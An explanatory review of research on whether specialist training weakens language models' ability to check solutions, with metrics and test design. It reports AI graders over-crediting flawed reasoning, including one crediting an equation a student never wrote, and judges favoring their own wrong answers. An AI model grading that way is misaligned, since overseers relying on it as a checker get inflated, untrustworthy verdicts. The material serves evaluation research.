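# Does training a language model as a specialist weaken its ability to check work in its field?

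## What checking means for a language model, and how specialists are trained

A specialist language model has been further trained to produce work in a single field, such as formal proofs or clinical answers. A generalist has been further trained to follow instructions across many fields. Checking, or verification, is a separate task in which the model receives a problem and a finished answer, its own or someone else's, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use models as checkers to grade other models and to pick one answer out of many. A specialist model may not be the best choice for checking work in its field, even though people often choose human specialists for this, as when a hospital asks one cardiologist to review another.

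A school problem shows the difference between the two jobs. Jeff has 60 toy cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had a model write a solution that arrives at 20 without deriving it. The solution rests on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the claim that any number other than 20 would be impossible. GPT 6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gave this solution full marks. It credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote, and treated the invented principle as a matter of style. The example is arguable because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which a lenient teacher might accept as a check.

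The nine reasoning models in the study each solved at least 94.7% of the problems. But when a solution had a right answer and broken reasoning, GPT 5 marked it as flawed only 51.6% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 83.4% of the time. The models did well when answer and reasoning were both right or both wrong, which suggests that they were largely judging by the answer. Sun and colleagues confirmed this on four open-weight models. They took flawed solutions that the models had passed and changed only the final number, and the verdict flipped in 50% to 87% of cases. The gap was small among 195 adults, who were right 80.8% of the time when solving problems and 74.5% of the time when marking the flawed solutions. However, the adults had only the easier problems, and they did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

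A model can often act as a judge by solving the problem again and comparing answers. This does not work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

### Two ways of training a specialist

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect problems with worked solutions, including the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At each point in a solution the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model so that the token in the example becomes more probable. For a problem x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to minimize is

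loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This kind of training rewards the model for matching the example. Every token counts equally, so each token in an argument's key inference counts no more than the "therefore" before it. The examples are also nearly always good solutions, so the model practices continuing sound arguments but rarely practices stopping at an unsound one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at each problem instead of on worked solutions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name. A program tests each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with a stored answer or, for a formal proof, by running a proof checker such as Lean. Correct attempts earn a fixed reward, and all others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable.

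A common form of the update is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and each right attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempts a score of roughly +1.7 and the wrong ones roughly −0.6. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the right attempts and pushes down the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

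When a reward is called "verifiable", a program outside the model does the verifying and returns only a number. According to *FABSVer* (2026), the reward depends solely on whether the final output is correct, so developers don't have to annotate solutions step by step. As a result, a false step that doesn't make the answer wrong is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it.

Developers now combine the two methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO with prompts and rewards specific to that domain. Neither stage usually requires the model to judge a finished solution.

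Such training does give some practice in checking, because a model that notices and fixes a mistake partway through will earn more rewards than one that continues without fixing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for phrases like "let me check". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, both families with heavy reasoning training, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, and fixing one's own unfinished work is different from judging a complete argument, but some of the skill might carry over.

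Some developers also deliberately train models to judge whether work is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a mathematics specialist trained to verify proofs as well as write them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase in which the model judges its own attempts. The developers added it because they found that even advanced reasoning models that produce good solutions often struggle to tell whether those solutions are correct.

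### Why people expected checking to be easier

To check a filled Sudoku grid, you confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the printed clues. Filling the empty grid may take a long search. As grids get larger, the time needed to check them grows slowly, while the time needed to solve them grows exponentially in the worst case for every known method. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factoring as another example, since finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them together to confirm the result is trivial.

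A particular model may be unable to check an answer even when the procedure is easy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 4-by-4 Sudokus to Qwen-2 base models, had each model judge its own grids, and measured accuracy before and after discarding the grids it rejected. Filtering raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, from 8.8% to about 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained plenty of graded mathematics but very little Sudoku checking.

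Factual recall offers no such shortcut, because someone who does not know the capital of a country is poorly placed to mark another person's answer. On a set of 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found that self-checking improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Lu and colleagues found, across 37 models and nine tasks, that checking helped much more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that rest on scientific or social knowledge. Clinical answers depend at least partly on recall, so good results for checkers in mathematics are weak evidence about medicine.

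In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked each model's ability to state and to confirm them. The models could confirm the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined gradually. GPT 5.4, a larger commercial model, showed a similar gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

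The conflict with the trivia result probably arises because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers from outside the model. In the trivia test, each model judged its own answers, so the wrong ones were already plausible to the model.

In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an invented fact with a new version. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. This matters for specialists in fields where accepted answers change. A clinical model retrained on revised guidelines, for example, could plausibly keep accepting outdated advice, though the study did not test this.

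Long arguments are also hard to check because one wrong step invalidates a proof, and nothing marks which step it is. A checker that judged each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get through a sound 40-step proof without a false alarm only about 67% of the time. Relaxing its standard to avoid false alarms would let real errors through. Zhou and colleagues found, across 12 benchmarks, that errors from strong models are harder to detect than errors from weak ones. They also found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking, which is some encouragement for using a specialist. On the hardest problems, however, this relationship appears only above a threshold of ability.

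Language models tend to be too lenient when checking work. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) identifies over-grading as the main failure on its competition proofs. Taking the majority grade from 16 attempts did slightly worse than using a single attempt, because most attempts gave the same inflated grade.

### Direct comparisons of solving and checking

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, directly tested the old expectation. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. The gap appeared in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted correct work more reliably than they rejected incorrect work, and they missed small local errors in otherwise sound solutions.

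If anything, the comparison favors checking. With two possible verdicts and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, blind guessing scores 50%, while guessing the answer to an open-ended problem scores close to nothing. However, an explicit rubric improved the verdicts, so some of the shortfall in checking may come from leaving the model to work out for itself what counts as an error.

Earlier work raised similar doubts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested models ranging from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4-turbo on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. The chosen answers scored significantly better than answers drawn at random from the same set in only two of the comparisons. On school mathematics, one LLaMA-2 chat model scored 42.5% with random answers and 36.6% with chosen ones,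 while GPT-4-turbo scored 93.6% with random answers and 94.3% with chosen ones.

This does not prove that models cannot judge, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A model whose answers are nearly all right, or nearly all alike, has little to choose between, and models chose better when Jiang and colleagues swapped in more obviously wrong alternatives. They also gave any reply in the wrong format the score of the worst available answer. Such replies often made up less than 5% of the total, but many of the differences were only a point or two.

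### Three meanings of "erosion"

A finished model that solves problems better than it checks them may never have been a good checker, so the gap alone doesn't show that it lost any ability. Sun and colleagues suspect that the gap they found comes from training that rewards only right answers, but they state that they did not test this. One of their own results fits poorly with that explanation: process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, failed in similar ways. Anyone who says that checking ability eroded needs to specify what declined and relative to what, because "erosion" can refer to three different claims.

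In the simplest case, checking gets worse with training, and the specialist judges the same solutions less accurately than its base model or an earlier version did. The model has then lost some of its ability to check, perhaps through catastrophic forgetting (the loss of an earlier ability through training on something else), and the earlier version would be the better checker.

Another possibility is that checking stays level while solving improves. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate solutions did not improve its verification of its own answers, but training it to verify them did improve its solutions, on several benchmarks by about as much as ordinary training would have. In this case, going back to an earlier version of the model would not improve checking. The risk is that people see the solving score rise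 and trust the model's checking more than they should.

The last claim is that a model remains useful for checking other models' work but becomes less useful for checking its own. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen base models with versions trained to reason. Solving accuracy rose by 35.4% on average for Qwen3 and by 8.2% for Qwen2.5. Verifier gain, which measures how much more often accepted answers are correct than answers overall, fell when the models checked themselves and rose when they checked models from other families. Part of the fall could come from the higher solving accuracy, since a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from checking. But after training, the models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which having fewer errors to catch cannot explain.

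## How to measure whether a specialist has lost the ability to check

All three claims depend on comparing the specialist with another model. The best choice is a generalist trained from the same base model, because the two then share their size, architecture and pretraining data, and differ only in their later training. A medical model and an unrelated commercial assistant differ in so many other ways that a gap between them is weak evidence of what medical training does.

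A gap between a specialist and a matched generalist still doesn't prove that the specialist lost ability, because the generalist's own further training may have taught it to give verdicts. Showing a loss requires a third model, either the base model or a version of the specialist saved before specialist training began. Base models are awkward to test because they have had little training in following instructions, so Song and colleagues put four examples in every prompt.

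All the models need the same prompt and the same room to reason, and more than one prompt is worth trying. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models check solutions to recent olympiad problems. When asked to identify the first wrong step, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52 out of 100 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B scored 45. When the models were asked for a verdict on every step, and the researchers worked out the first wrong step from those verdicts, Gemini scored 63 and Seed-OSS scored 34. The change of prompt widened the gap between the two models from 7 points to 29.

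### Choosing the solutions

Both models should judge the same set of solutions. If each judged only its own answers, the specialist would probably have the harder test, because errors from stronger solvers are harder to catch.

Labeling solutions by their final answer alone penalizes a checker for catching real flaws in solutions that reach the right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to find the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% on grade-school problems and in 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. Zhou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both label by the final answer, so their results are about recognizing right answers and not necessarily sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on it, and discarded about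 30%. This makes the labels more trustworthy but probably also removes many of the borderline cases that a working checker would meet.

The solutions should come from several different models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this because each model has its own habits. In *Hard2Verify*, three models checked one another's solutions, and all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test set with solutions from a single model could make every checker look better or worse than it is.

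In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue for taking all the answers from a single model, because a judge can succeed by recognizing style if right answers tend to come from one model and wrong answers from another. They took all 350 of their answer pairs from GPT-4o and accept that this may make the test unusually hard for GPT-4o itself. A good compromise is to use several models and take equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each, so that a judge can't use style to tell which solutions are right. Zhou and colleagues came close to this by sampling 64 attempts at each problem from each of 15 models and keeping four right and four wrong ones where they could.

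The wrong solutions should also contain mistakes that models really make. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested models that check statements about videos. Some wrong statements denied that an event had happened, while others got a detail of the event wrong, which is a more common mistake. Choosing a checker by its results on the denials lowered accuracy on the wrong details by 8.9 points. Planting errors in good solutions takes little effort, but those errors may also differ from the ones models usually make.

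### Judging unaided or matching a reference

Many "verifier" benchmarks test whether a model can match a response to a known answer, which is a different skill from checking the work itself. In Li, Li and colleagues' *VerifyBench* (2025), the checker receives a science or mathematics question, a model's response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The hard part is recognizing that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same thing, or that two formulas are equal. This skill is useful for computing rewards during reinforcement learning. But a model could have it without being able to follow the argument, and it doesn't help a model check a new proof or diagnosis, because nobody has the answer yet.

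The term "specialized verifier" adds to the confusion. Li and colleagues report that specialized verifiers reach the highest accuracy, but these models were fine-tuned to compare answers with references. The result is not evidence about whether a model trained to solve problems can check solutions.

A reference solution makes a large difference to human checkers too. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they hesitated over olympiad solutions when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. To find out whether a specialist can check work unaided, testers have to use the reference solution only for labeling the work and leave it out of the prompt.

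### Repeating the test on the specialist's own answers

The shared set measures how well the specialist checks work in general. In a second round, both the specialist and the generalist should judge the specialist's own answers. Otherwise, a high acceptance rate has at least three possible explanations: the specialist is lenient with everyone, its errors are convincing to any checker, or it has particular trouble with its own errors.

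Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these explanations for six models, three of them medical specialists, on questions about medical images. Every model judged the same wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with one term for each checker's general leniency, one for how convincing each model's errors were, and one for cases where a model was checking its own answer. The last term was positive for all six models and multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by between 2.32 and 8.53. A checker that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

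### What the scores measure and what they hide

Nearly every score uses two rates. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Papers usually call them the true and false positive rates. Neither rate is enough alone to judge a checker, since one that accepts everything has a perfect t of 100% but also an f of 100%, the worst possible.

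Suppose a model checks its own answers before and after specialist training. Before training, it solves 50% of problems, and it accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. After training, it solves 80% of problems, and it accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it used to accept 450 right ones and 150 wrong ones. It now accepts 760 right ones and 120 wrong ones.

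| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right (p) | 50% | 80% |
| True acceptance rate (t) | 90% | 95% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Precision | 75% | 86.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 67.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 78.8% | 56.3% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verifier gain | 25 points | 6.4 points |
| Gain divided by room left | 0.50 | 0.32 |

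**Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that are correct, pt + (1 − p)(1 − f). In the example, it rises after training even though the model accepts wrong answers at twice the rate, because fewer of the answers it checks are wrong. Accepting every answer would have scored 80% after training, only four points below the model's 84%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, rises for much the same reason.

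**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the checker's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones:

balanced accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2.

It doesn't depend on p, and it falls from 80% to 67.5%. Some papers instead report t − f, called Youden's J, which ranks checkers in the same order but gives 0 for guessing. The main score in *VerifierBench* (2026) is t − f as a percentage, averaged over tasks.

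J matters in practice because, as Collot and colleagues point out, when a checker grades two other models, the gap it reports between their pass rates is the true gap multiplied by J. In the example, J falls from 0.60 to 0.35, so a true gap of 10 points would show up as 6 points before training and 3.5 after. This holds only if the checker has the same t and f for both models, which it won't if it favors answers like its own.

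Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. A checker that accepted 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would also score 67.5%, and it might be much safer than the other for clinical work.

**The harmonic mean** of accuracy on right and wrong answers punishes lopsided checkers:

harmonic mean = 2t(1 − f) / (t + 1 − f).

Zheng and colleagues call this harmonic mean "F1", and Pandit and colleagues call it "Balanced F1". The usual F1 score instead combines precision with t, and it rises from 0.82 to 0.90 in the example. When judging single steps in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% but a harmonic mean of 25%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 14% of wrong ones. A coin flip would score 50% on both measures. So a lenient checker can have a low harmonic mean and still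 have some ability to tell right from wrong.

**The Matthews correlation** is a correlation between verdicts and labels, from −1 to 1. Writing TP and FP for the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted, and FN and TN for the numbers of right and wrong answers rejected,

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, favor the MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also prefer it to balanced accuracy, in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Its drawback for detecting a change in a checker is that it also depends on the share of right answers in the test set. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers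 (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f) has an MCC of 0.61 when half the answers are right and 0.39 when 95% are. A balanced test set removes this problem, and the choice between the MCC and balanced accuracy then matters little.

**Accuracy in both orders** applies when the checker sees two answers, one right and one wrong, and picks the better one. Models often favor whichever answer comes first (or second). An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026) always put the correct answer first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only the layout. The usual remedy, for which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives the formula, is to show each pair twice with the order swapped and count it only if the checker is right both times:

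accuracy in both orders = pairs judged correctly both times / all pairs.

Independent coin flips score 25% on this measure, and always picking the first answer scores 0%. A score of 40% is therefore better than chance, though it can look worse beside measures where chance is 50%. The measure doesn't distinguish a checker that strongly favors one position from one that is consistently wrong. It also can't detect leniency, because the checker has to prefer one of the answers. A model could score well and still accept almost any answer shown to it alone.

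### Strictness or discernment

In the example, balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean may have fallen because the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it kept that ability but became more lenient. If a checker scores each answer and accepts those above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off alone could move t from 90% to 95% and f from 30% to 60%.

Testers can ask both models for scores instead of verdicts, then compare t and f at every possible cut-off. A common summary is the area under the resulting curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If training left that area unchanged, a stricter cut-off may be enough to repair the checker. Testers should choose the cut-off on separate labeled data, as Collot and colleagues advise, or the repaired checker will look better than it is.

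### Verifier gain and the room left

Verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues introduced, is precision minus the solver's accuracy:

gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. In the example, the improvement falls from 25 points to 6.4.

Some of that fall was inevitable, because the factor 1 − p shrinks toward zero as the solver's accuracy nears 100%. If the model in the example had kept its old acceptance rates while its solving accuracy rose to 80%, the gain would still have dropped to 12.3 points. So about two thirds of the fall comes from better solving, and the rest comes from worse checking.

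The simplest correction is to divide the gain by the room left for improvement, 1 − p. This gives 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 before training and 0.064 / 0.20 = 0.32 after. Song and colleagues divide separately for each problem and then average the results, which can give a different figure because problems with little room left count as much as the others.

Dividing by 1 − p doesn't fully correct for solving ability, because the result, p(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f), still rises with p. With its old acceptance rates and its new solving ability, the model would have scored 0.62, so its actual score of 0.32 should be compared with 0.62, not its old score of 0.50. The corrected figure therefore understates the damage here, and it could hide a small loss entirely. Testing both models on the same fixed set of solutions avoids this problem because p is then the same for both.

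Gain also doesn't reflect how many attempts the checker rejects. A checker that accepted 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would have the same gain as one that accepted 90% and 30%, but the solver would need about 17 attempts per accepted answer instead of fewer than two. All of these scores also depend on how the tester counts unreadable verdicts. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance, while *VerifierBench* counts it as a failure.

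### Reporting uncertainty

Suppose the specialist and the generalist judge the same 400 wrong solutions. Both accept 100 of them, the specialist alone accepts another 35, and the generalist alone accepts another 15. The specialist's false acceptance rate is 5 points higher. Treating the two rates as coming from separate test sets gives a 95% margin of about 6.4 points either way, so the difference could be chance. But the models disagree on only 50 solutions, and a paired calculation, which takes this into account, gives a margin of about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval excludes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences whenever an evaluation compares models.

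That calculation treats the 400 solutions as independent. They won't be if they are, say, four attempts at each of 100 problems, because attempts at the same problem often share a mistake. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. The standard remedy is to draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the solutions to each, and recompute the difference between the models. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies.

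Checkers also give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models changed about 14% of their verdicts when they judged the same pairs of answers again. Most questions produced few changes, but on the least consistent ones about half the verdicts flipped. Running the checker several times on each solution will average out much of this noise.

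A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the specialist kept its ability, because the test may have been too small to detect a loss. Someone who wants to rely on the specialist should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, perhaps 3 points of balanced accuracy, and use enough problems to rule out a loss of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance in a study of a different kind of change. It also compares two samples from the same model, so that any difference between them must be noise.

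## How to tell a format failure from lost judgment

A checker can score badly because its replies contain no verdict. A model that responds to every grading request by solving the problem again may still know good work from bad, and a different prompt may be enough to get it to give a verdict. The problem is more serious if a model gives clear verdicts that are no more accurate than guesses. Both models get a low score if the tester counts missing verdicts as wrong.

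*MR-GSM8K* (2023), an early benchmark of checking, had this problem. It has models grade solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, but the mathematics specialists of the time often solved the problems again instead. The verdicts of two specialists, WizardMath and MetaMath-70B, had zero correlation with the true labels, but for different reasons.

WizardMath gave the right verdict on 99.3% of correct solutions and 0.5% of wrong ones, so it accepted nearly everything. MetaMath-70B gave the right verdict on 7.8% of correct solutions and 0.3% of wrong ones. If all its verdicts had been readable, it would have rejected 92.2% of the correct solutions and accepted 99.7% of the wrong ones, and reversing its verdicts would have made it an excellent checker. It is far more likely that most of its replies contained no usable verdict and counted as failures. This is an inference from the rates,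 because the paper doesn't explain how it scored unreadable replies.

The zero scores hide the difference because the benchmark resets negative Matthews correlations to zero. On a balanced test set, MetaMath's rates taken at face value would give a correlation of about −0.92.

What true positive and true negative rates mean also depends on which class a paper counts as positive. In *MR-GSM8K* a positive is a correct solution, so a true positive rate of 99.3% and a true negative rate of 0.5% mean the checker accepts almost everything. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts a flawed proof as positive, so the same two rates there would mean the checker rejects almost everything.

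Worked examples in the prompt are the usual way to show a model what kind of reply to give, but they can lower its score. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 11.6 on *MR-GSM8K* without examples and 0.1 with three. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the drop can't be a loss of ability. Perhaps the extra mathematics problems in the prompt made the model more likely to start solving problems instead of checking solutions. But 11.6 is also a poor score, so the result doesn't show that the model is good at checking work.

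All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current specialists, but the ambiguity in the scores is still a problem.

### Format specialization

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) gave the name "format specialization" to what happens when a model trained on answers of one form starts giving that form of answer to unrelated requests. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though the prompt included an example of the kind of answer they wanted. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to translation requests were also "True" or "False".

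Every training example shares the same form of answer, so a model can learn the form before it learns anything about the content. To test this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the "True" and "False" labels so that they had no connection to the sentences and the data could teach only the form. They compared the directions in which the real and shuffled data moved the model's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step the similarity was close to 1, so the real data was teaching the model little besides the form. By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

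Their remedy has two training stages. The first keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains only a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt is too small to learn much of the task itself, so it mostly learns the form of the answer. The second stage trains the model with the soft prompt in place but fixed. Because the soft prompt already supplies the form, the model mostly has to learn the content. Users then remove the soft prompt for any task that needs a different kind of answer. Models trained this way did about as well on the trained task as ordinary fine-tuned models and lost much less of their ability on eight other tasks.

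One of the paper's examples shows how format can hide an ability. When asked to summarize a news report about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the original model wrote that he had won the British Grand Prix. After ordinary fine-tuning on the true-or-false data, the model's summary was "True". After two-stage fine-tuning on the same data, it correctly named the Italian Grand Prix. This is only one case, but the two-stage model also did better than the original on summarization in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another taught the model to stay closer to its source.

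A mathematics specialist would have the opposite tendency, since it was trained to write long solutions, not one-word verdicts. Most modern specialists are also trained on more varied data than a single true-or-false task, so the effect should be weaker. Only whoever trains the model can use the two-stage remedy.

### How current specialists lose format compliance

Medical training can still make a model much worse at following instructions. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on about 600,000 medical questions and answers. They tested the models before and after with IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

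| General model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 64.7 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 53.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 68.6 | 58.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.5 | 50.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 68.6 | 68.2 |

Training on the same medical data barely lowered one model's score but lowered two others' by more than 20 points. Gemma had the lowest learning rate of the six and still lost 23 points, so gentler training doesn't explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that one specialist will behave like another trained on the same material.

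Mixing in 10% general instruction data from Tulu 3 brought Apertus-70B back up to 61.9, but it reduced the medical version's lead over the original Apertus on open-ended clinical answers. Another language model rated the medical version's answers better 79.6% of the time without the general data and 57.7% of the time with it. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 68.6% to 71.7%.

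Format may also explain an odd result elsewhere in the paper. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a version of Apertus without the questions based on clinical guidelines. It scored 69.6% on MedQA but only 12.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test on which the original model had scored 43.3%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 12.8% is close to guessing. The model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, since it seems unlikely to have forgotten nearly everything outside medicine.

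None of these tests measures checking, and a model that ignores a word limit may still give clear verdicts. But a large drop on IFEval is a good reason to look for unreadable replies before drawing conclusions about a specialist's judgment.

Fine-tuning can also remove the reasoning before a verdict while leaving the verdict readable. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions. The example answers included explanations but not the separate block of reasoning that these models normally write first. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing usable reasoning blocks on chemistry questions, even as their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

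Qwen3-8B's habit of skipping its reasoning spread to mathematics. After the chemistry training, it wrote a complete reasoning block for 60% of grade-school problems and answered 80% of all the problems correctly. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a complete block, so it must have been right on only about 53% of the rest. Much of the problem was that the model often skipped its reasoning, so the overall score alone could overstate how much the chemistry training damaged its mathematics. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of skipping, since the model could have kept reasoning mainly on easier problems.

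A small detail in how developers prepare the data can cause a format failure. When an example has no reasoning, the training software either inserts an empty reasoning block or leaves the block out. Llama-R1-8B wrote complete reasoning for every grade-school problem after training with empty blocks, but for only 58% after training without them. Qwen3-8B did better without them. Twist and colleagues also tried keeping the empty block but excluding it from the loss, so the model was no longer trained to reproduce it. This preserved most of the mathematical reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, but Olmo-3-7B still produced complete reasoning only 69% of the time.

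Twist and colleagues tested models on answering questions and writing code, not on checking. But a checker with the same problem would presumably give worse verdicts, and counting unreadable replies wouldn't reveal the decline.

### Does training on long reasoning make this worse?

Many current specialist models learn to write long chains of thought, and there is some evidence that this makes them worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase, to 420 mathematics problems. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B did best, following all of its instructions in 50.7% of replies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, did so in about 9%.

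Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning reduced the general 7-billion-parameter model's score from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning alone reduced it to 10.5%, or to 14.5% with a small extra reward for using the expected reasoning markers. The other three models all started at 10% or lower and lost at most about two points, which could easily be chance on a test of 420 problems. So most of this experiment's evidence of harm comes from one model, which was not good at following instructions even before the training.

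Other results are mixed. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that open reasoning models followed instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, less than 25% of the time. Such failures matter less for checking, where the verdict comes after the reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score only from 62.4 to 59.8. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), GPT-5 broke fewer instructions than two older reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1.

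A model can therefore reason at length and still follow the required format. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples looks like the greater risk to format compliance. A plausible reason, given in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), is that imitating complete reasoning traces can tie a model to a narrow style, especially when there are few examples.

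### Counting and scoring unreadable replies

When a specialist scores badly, testers should first count how many of its replies contain a verdict, separately for right and wrong solutions. They should also read a few dozen of the replies that don't seem to have one. If a reply says "this argument holds", the scoring program missed a verdict and needs fixing. If a reply breaks off in the middle, the model may need a higher length limit. If the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution it was given, it has the habit that *MR-GSM8K* exposed. For a reasoning model, testers should also count the replies with complete reasoning, and compare accuracy with and without it.

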